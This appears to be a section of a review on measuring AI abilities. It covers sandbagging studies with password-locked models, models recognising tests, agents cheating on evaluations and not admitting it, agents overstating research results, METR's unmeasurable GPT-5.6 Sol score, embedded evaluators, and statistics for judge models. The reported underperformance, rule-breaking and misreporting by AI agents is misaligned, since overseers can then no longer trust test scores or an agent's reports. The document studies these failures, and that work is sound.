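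Test results also depend on the tools and instructions an evaluator provides. *Frontier Lag* cites the evaluation organization Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools often succeed with them. Even a small change in the prompt can affect results. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

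Strong elicitation can be expensive. One app cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on writing it and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks in Epoch's MirrorCode benchmark cost $2,600, with the model working for 19 days without help. Few evaluators can afford hundreds of such runs, so most benchmarks consist of shorter tasks with tighter limits.

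*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much a benchmark misses by giving one model one try. It covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks, and compares the best single model with an ideal selection from several models at the same cost. Choosing the right model for each question cut the error rate by 54%, and choosing among several attempts as well cut it by 82%. With both, an error rate of 20% would fall to 3.6%.

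Those figures assume a selector that always recognizes the right answer. A programmer with reliable tests can come close to that, but a reader with five versions of a legal argument cannot. The larger reduction also reflects what a group of models can do together, so it doesn't estimate how much a test underrates any one of them.

Refusals are easier to deal with if the evaluator counts them. Suppose a model refuses 15 of 100 tasks and completes 60 of the other 85. Its score is 60%, but it completed 71% of the tasks it attempted. The higher figure may be too favorable if the model refused the hardest tasks.

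### Hidden abilities

A model might also score lower on a test than it could, either because of its training or as a deliberate strategy. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows what they could have scored.

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor solutions of a model with 1 billion. An evaluator without the password would see only poor solutions, but the researchers could use the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

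They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training the model on a single good solution was often enough to restore most of it. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on an easily recognized subset of the problems also restored performance on the rest.

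When many of the demonstrations were wrong, the method did not bring the model to its full performance, however many demonstrations the model saw. Reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability when the researchers had no good solutions but could recognize one, as long as the available solutions were not too bad. Evaluators could therefore have trouble measuring abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them.

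Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could identify such models without being told. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 hours of working time to read the models' outputs, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that underperformed and wrongly flagging all three that performed normally.

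The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than expected from coin tosses. Training on one correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in both underperforming models. But training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, because the higher score is useful either way.

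Demonstrations from other tests did not help, and neither did training the models not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password may be easier to bypass than a strategy a model has developed for itself. Their underperforming models were all based on Llama 3.3 70B, and one team's results with a handful of models cannot show how often evaluators would be fooled in practice.

### Models that recognize a test

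Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes their scores a less reliable guide to what they do in ordinary use. The effect is hard to correct for, partly because researchers measure recognition in different ways. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was statistically significant. A model that seems good at recognizing tests by one measure may therefore seem poor at it by another. The models' judgments about whether they were being tested mostly followed the format of the task, so tasks that look less like a standard benchmark may reduce the problem.

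### Successes and failures

A clean success proves that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that one attempt failed. A success is clean only if the scoring is right, the model had not seen the answer before, no one else did the difficult part, and luck is an unlikely explanation. A single correct answer to a multiple-choice question fails the last condition. The iPhone app is fairly strong evidence by this standard, since an agent is very unlikely to publish a working app by accident, and the help the agent received with its login details involved no programming.

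Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder than proving that it has one. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one containing a French dictionary in a test of French vocabulary, does not count. An evaluator who has tried 50 prompts cannot rule out that another would work. Still, repeated failures are evidence that the model lacks the ability, and that evidence is stronger if the model has had good tools, a large budget and training on correct examples.

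How much a model's failures matter depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should worry even if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts. A manager who wants to hand the company's accounts to a model needs to know how often it gets them right, and a failure caused by a bad prompt counts if the staff would use the same prompt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting success rates, or success per dollar spent, alongside a model's best result where possible.

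### Sampling error

Even a test with none of these faults covers only a sample of possible tasks. If a model solves 12 of 20 tasks, its observed success rate is 60%, but its true rate over all tasks of that kind could be quite different. A common 95% interval includes every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.60 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 20)

If a model solves 12 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If a second model solves 15 of the same tasks, its interval runs from 53% to 89%, and the test cannot establish which model is better. Even if the second model solved every task the first one did, the only evidence that it is better would be the three additional tasks it solved.

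With 500 tasks, the interval around 60% narrows to 56–64%, but adding tasks reduces only sampling error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, yet the models' scores from METR's maintainers were still 24 points lower than their automatic scores. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which is seldom true when they are chosen because they were easy to obtain.

A run of failures leaves a similar uncertainty. If a model has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of failing 30 times in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

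p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. The upper limit after n failures in a row is roughly 3 ÷ n, so an evaluator would need about 300 failures in a row to lower it to 1%. A 10% success rate matters when someone can keep trying, because it gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

Repeating a task reveals little about how a model would do on other tasks. In the terminal experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts to add login tokens to a network service. Those failures imply a success rate of at most about 9%, but only on that task. Similarly, five attempts at each of 20 tasks are not equivalent to 100 separate tasks. If a model always solves the same 12 and never solves the other eight, the interval for its success rate on new tasks is 39% to 78%, whether it attempts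 each task once or five times.

Both kinds of repetition are expensive for long agentic tasks. At $2,600 a run, 30 attempts at the MirrorCode task would cost $78,000, and 300 would cost $780,000.

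## Reports from laboratories and outside evaluators

Evaluators can check an agent's account of its finished work against logs of the commands it ran and the files it changed. In evaluations published in 2026, some agents exaggerated their results or did not admit to breaking the rules, while others reported poor results accurately. Developers' statements about their models also need checking, but outsiders often cannot see the evidence behind those statements.

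### Agents' accounts of finished work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Each task has rules about what the model may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside these rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. All five models in the study tried to cheat in some of their runs. The rate of attempts did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

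AISI found these attempts with a model judge that read each model's reasoning and actions. The judge may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden, they did not reliably acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted an action but called it acceptable, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

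Such answers are a poor basis for correcting a test score. If a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by cheating, and admits to four of those 10, an evaluator who relies on its admissions will credit it with 36 honest passes instead of 30. The models' written reasoning was no more reliable as a check. It often didn't mention the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

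A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, so any pass would have been false. The model being tested tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes any ability score. As far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published results, but it expects such checks to become less effective as models improve.

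Agents can also exaggerate work they did within the rules. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch could measure the exaggeration because it knew the human method's gain, but no such figure is available when an agent works on an unsolved research problem.

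Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found more accurate reporting. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

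The researchers read the agents' code and logs and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. One agent noticed that a new experiment seemed to reverse its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error.

The agents' reviews of their own papers were also unfavorable. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent, a helper that saw only the draft and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, the subagents never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, although they mixed the most serious ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, without changing the research.

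These verdicts look much better than the overconfident patch reviews that Kaddour and colleagues collected, but two rejected papers cannot show whether the subagents were good judges. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done equally well. AUROC compares successes with failures, so it cannot be calculated without at least one success.

The agents also gave too much weight to a favorable review. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while two other tools and the subagents were much more critical. In their final reports, both agents cited the favorable review as important context. A client who read only those reports would have thought better of the work than one who read all the reviews.

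A paper can describe its experiments accurately and still draw an unjustified conclusion. One agent tested a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". The subagent had raised much the same objection, noting that the failure of six statistics does not show that all others would fail. Comparing the paper with the log would not have revealed this error, because the agent had run the experiments it described.

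People did not predict the results very well either. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software, and saw nearly all the same weaknesses.

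### Broken rules and the score of GPT-5.6 Sol

Rule-breaking had a much larger effect on one of METR's best-known measures, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. The method fits a curve to the results:

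chance of success = σ(k × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets the steepness of the curve. This is the formula from item response theory, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

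| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | |

The estimates differ so much because few tasks are long enough to show where the model starts to fail. Suppose ten tasks take a person about 16 hours each, and the model solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator leaves those five tasks out. The time horizon is below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the other two, but the evaluator cannot tell how far above without longer tasks.

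METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts would be fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not solve. If it cheats more on tasks it can't solve, excluding those attempts overstates its ability. In this case, excluding them also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

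The cheating rate may depend on the prompts and task wording, so another evaluator could get a different figure from the same model. METR did not consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

METR did not get a usable score from its own evaluation, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

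### Developers' figures and outside figures

Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but a different score from an outside evaluator does not prove that the developer was dishonest. The two may have used different software, budgets or versions of the model. Changing only the software changed GLM-5.2's score on terminal tasks. Outside evaluators may also have less time to find a good configuration. Some have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, while others have had less than a week or no access. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding software for GPT-5.6 Sol, which should reduce this kind of gap.

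Choosing which results to publish can also raise a score. Suppose a developer tries five equally good configurations, each on a fresh sample of 100 tasks, and the true success rate is always 80%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The best of five such scores is on average about 1.16 standard errors too high, so the developer would typically publish a score of about 85%. An outsider who repeated the winning configuration on new tasks would get about 80%. Neither has made an error in the test, and the gap would disappear if the developer published all five scores or ran the best configuration again.

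Developers also choose which abilities to report and where. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model and said this help had saved researchers several weeks. The claim bears directly on whether the model can speed up AI research, but the 81-page system card, in which OpenAI reports its tests of the model, does not mention it.

A developer and an outside evaluator can agree on a number and still give readers different impressions of it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR, which had read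 the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which could also describe 1.1.

METR then ran a longer study inside Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

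Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis mattered about as much as the statistical uncertainty in the main estimate. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That would be compatible with Anthropic's public statement, although the speed of research and the speed at which models improve are not quite the same.

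Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But METR worked mostly from data that Anthropic supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sets of tests. METR could more easily catch a mistake in Anthropic's analysis or a misleading summary than an error in the underlying scores.

### Access for embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too limited, because a company may use a model internally long before the public can, the risks depend partly on how the company monitors it, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that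 tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

A test of a company's released model shows what customers can use, but the company may already have a stronger one. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could disclose in the public report.

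In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

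OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work mostly concerns models' behavior and the systems that monitor it, and is relevant to ability mainly because cheating and deception can distort test scores. METR, for instance, is to look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed in its largest training run of this kind. The table compares three of the arrangements.

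| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A few models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Company's rights over the report | Can redact confidential information but cannot veto the report | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redactions of confidential information |
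| Further limit | Some redactions are hard even to describe | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No published results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

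Critics think these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

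In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four assessors good choices but regards the program as a retreat from Altman's promise. He quotes a useful safeguard in Apollo's terms, which allow Apollo to disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said and to explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Laboratories have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Their training methods are valuable to competitors, and each additional organization that holds confidential information gives attackers another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes no sensitive information leaked.

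### Independence, access and evidence

Apollo Research argues that an outside evaluator can make a developer's claim more credible without giving away secrets, because it can examine confidential material and report only its conclusion. Developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but an outside group can build specialized skills and use them at several companies.

How far readers can trust an outside evaluation depends partly on the evaluator's independence. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR and Transluce accept no payment for their embedded work, although the companies cover the cost of using their models. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions, so that readers can see how much freedom it had when they judge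 its findings.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. If it hopes to be invited back, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and a company that selects its evaluators can avoid those it expects to be difficult. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is less clearly independent than the others. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its work to a contractor's and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

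An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as money. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. According to METR, both sides understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

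If a company can block a report and forbid any mention of the block, a series of favorable reports could mean either that the models did well or that the company suppressed unfavorable ones. A right to disclose redactions partly solves this problem, because readers learn that something is missing, though not what it is.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can remain hidden from readers even when outside evaluators have extensive access. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations,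 so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

A committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information, because doing so could help other developers move faster. She accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

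The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the difficulty. Access allows an evaluator to reach a well-founded conclusion, but a reader who cannot see the evidence has to rely on the evaluator's judgment. That is better than relying on the developer's judgment alone, especially if the evaluator has criticized developers before, but it is much weaker than a test that others can repeat.

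Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is too immature for talk of auditing. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to check it, but companies seldom make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI. Even good scores on a company's tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. She thinks the evidence itself should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders cannot examine.

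Her argument is weaker for many questions about ability, because accepted tests exist and anyone with enough money can run them on a public model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise stresses repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise as well as access, EconoTimes reports. But the public can't run tests on models that a company keeps for internal use. Transluce will examine at least one such model at OpenAI but cannot publish the results, so the public may learn least about the models for which outside testing is hardest to replace.

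Researchers with no tie to a developer can have biases too. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position on whether AI will soon improve itself could influence how they conduct their studies. They recruited collaborators with other views and want to include committed opponents in future work. The human reviewers in their study also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team released the reviews and survey answers, but could publish the detailed logs for only one of the two projects because the human paper behind the other was still unpublished.

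## The statistics of combining the three sources

An evaluator usually has a few test results or expert reviews and many more statements and grades from models, which cost little to collect. The value of adding these statements and grades depends on how much more often they are favorable after the evaluated model succeeds than after it fails.

### What one statement is worth

Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of its tasks, and reports "I solved it" after 85% of its successes and 72% of its failures. These rates are illustrative, though the 72% has some basis. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review patches in the ordinary way, 72% of the failed patches received a rating of 70% or higher. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the statement:

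odds after the statement = odds before × (rate after successes ÷ rate after failures)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, 0.85 ÷ 0.72 = 1.18. A claim of success therefore raises the odds from 30:70, or 0.43, to 0.51, and the chance of success from 30% to about 34%. If the model does not claim success, the ratio is 0.15 ÷ 0.28 = 0.54 and the chance falls to 19%. The absence of a claim is therefore more informative than a claim, but it occurs on only 24% of tasks.

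Telling the reviewers to search for bugs cut the rate of favorable reviews after failures from 72% to 45%. If the rate after successes had stayed at 85%, a favorable review would have raised the chance of success to 45%. The actual increase was probably smaller, because the search also lowered the reviewers' confidence in correct patches.

Raising the probability that a patch is correct from 30% to 80% takes a likelihood ratio of 9.3. A test that passes 95% of correct patches and 10% of incorrect ones would be enough. For a model's own claim of success to be enough, a model that claims success on 85% of its correct patches would have to claim it on only 9% of its incorrect ones.

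Likelihood ratios multiply when statements are independent given the outcome, so five such statements with a ratio of 1.18 each would raise the chance to about 50%. But models share many mistakes, so five real reviews usually count as far fewer independent ones.

### Correcting a judge with expert grades

Evaluators often want a model's average score rather than a verdict on one answer. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge's average can be far from correct even if the judge usually agrees with experts. At 85% agreement, the average could be 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. Without further information, the judge's ranking of two models is certain to be right only if they are more than 30 points apart.

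A judge's mistakes can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the other 20 incorrectly, then grades two models against its own answers. Both models get the first 80 right, but Model X gets 5 of the other 20 right, while Model Y gets 15. The judge marks an answer correct when it repeats the judge's mistake, which X does on 15 questions and Y on 5. The judge therefore gives X a score of 95 and Y a score of 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

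Grading more answers with the same judge would not help. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, instead use a small set of trusted labels to estimate the error in a large set of predictions. Applied to a judge, the method is

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (expert grade − judge's grade) on the expert-graded items

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 of them, and their acceptance rate is 8 percentage points below the judge's on the same 200. The estimate of the experts' acceptance rate for all 10,000 answers is then 70 − 8 = 62%.

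The judge's grades help show whether the 200 answers are typical. If the judge accepts 74% of them but 70% of all 10,000, the sample probably contains too many good answers. The experts' average of 66% would then be too high, and subtracting the 4-point difference corrects it to 62%.

The standard error has one part for each set of items:

standard error = √(variance of judge's grades ÷ 10,000 + variance of the differences ÷ 200)

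Each difference is −1, 0 or 1. If judge and experts disagree on 20% of answers, the variance of the differences is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194, and the standard error is

√(0.21 ÷ 10,000 + 0.194 ÷ 200) = 0.031

or 3.1 points. If they disagree on only 8%, all of them answers that the judge wrongly accepts, it is 2.0 points. The expert grades alone would give 3.4 points. The formula treats the two sets as separate samples, but an overlap of 200 in 10,000 hardly matters.

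If disagreement reaches 30%, the corrected estimate is less precise than the expert grades alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the expert-graded items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The weight that minimizes the error is about 0.87 at 8% disagreement and 0.59 at 20%.

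Another correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

estimate = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table gives the standard errors for the example, in percentage points.

| Disagreement | Experts alone | Original method | Tuned method | Error-rate correction |
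|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

The order of the last three columns follows from results that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In large samples, the original method is always more precise than the error-rate correction, and for yes-or-no grades the tuned method is as precise as possible. In small samples, the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few expert grades, and *No Free Lunch*, an exact analysis of such samples, finds that the tuned method does not always help.

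### Reusing old expert grades

The error-rate correction has an advantage when the expert-graded answers differ from the rest. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and experts graded answers from an older model that was right 75% of the time. The judge accepted 0.9 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 75% of those answers, which matches the model's accuracy, so there was no gap to correct. A new model is right 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 60% of its answers. Prediction-powered inference with the old grades would still estimate 60%, but the error-rate correction gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%.

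For this reason, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the error-rate correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The correction still works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. If the new model's mistakes are more persuasive, or the judge favors its style, either method will give misleading results when it relies on old grades. Dorner and colleagues therefore assume that an evaluator must remeasure the judge's bias for each model.

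Lee and colleagues also asked when their correction beats using the same number of expert grades on the test itself. For the correction to win, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right at least about 85% of the time, even if it can grade unlimited answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. The Chatbot Arena result is partly due to the choice of the least precise correction. The tuned method might have gained a little from the same judges.

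### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by how many expert grades its verdicts can replace. With unlimited judged answers, each expert grade is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

expert grades without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. In the example, r² is 0.32 at 20% disagreement and 0.70 at 8%, so 200 expert grades could do the work of about 290 or 660. The same formula applies to self-reports. With the illustrative rates of 85% and 72%, r² is only 0.02, and unlimited statements from the model would make 100 test results worth about 102.

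By their main theorem, r² is at most one half when the judge's grades are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers. Using the judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert grades needed.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and its 10 errors are rejections of correct ones. The 80 answers it accepts are then all correct, and the 20 it rejects are half right and half wrong. Taking the judge's verdicts into account reduces the variance of a grade from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each expert grade is worth 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = 1.8 grades without the judge. This value approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%.

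Other judges with the same accuracy are much less useful. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct. A model that grades its own work by answering each question again, and always gives the same answer, also accepts everything, so its accuracy as a judge equals its own score.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator chooses the expert-graded items uniformly at random, uses a method with no systematic error, and treats the grades as yes-or-no outcomes without modeling how they depend on the questions. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. Where checking is easier, as it was for mathematics in JudgeBench, or where experts have written detailed checkpoints, a judge can be right more often than the model, and the limit rises. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each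 expert grade could be worth up to 4 grades. If it makes a tenth as many, each could be worth up to 20.

Letting the judge give probabilities helps, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with these probabilities. On MMLU, using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its verdicts always reduced the number of expert grades needed. The total reduction was still less than twofold when evaluating the stronger Claude 3.5 and slightly weaker models such as GPT-4. It was just over twofold for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge.

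With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor on MMLU was often well below two and exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Newer judges would save more labels when grading the same models. The proof applies to them too, though, and an evaluator testing the strongest available model will often have no judge that is clearly better at the task.

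Newer methods try to relax the conditions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds outside information to the estimate in the form of constraints on the judge's error rates, so the result is only as reliable as those constraints. Another approach divides the items into groups and corrects each group separately. Dorner and colleagues found that for frontier models this rarely reduced the grading needed by more than a factor of two compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups. Grading a non-uniform sample of items departs further from the theorem's conditions and requires some forecast of which items will be informative.

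### Forecasts from past results

An assessor is a separate program that learns from a model's past results to predict whether the model will succeed on a new item. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested simple assessors that read only the question, before the model had seen it. The paper used four methods to turn the text into numbers and trained three kinds of classifier on each version, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor across 41 language models.

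On new questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro, most assessors were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. Predictions were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Predicting a model's result on a single question this way is evidently much harder than predicting which subjects will be difficult for it. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, other models' subject scores had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's own.

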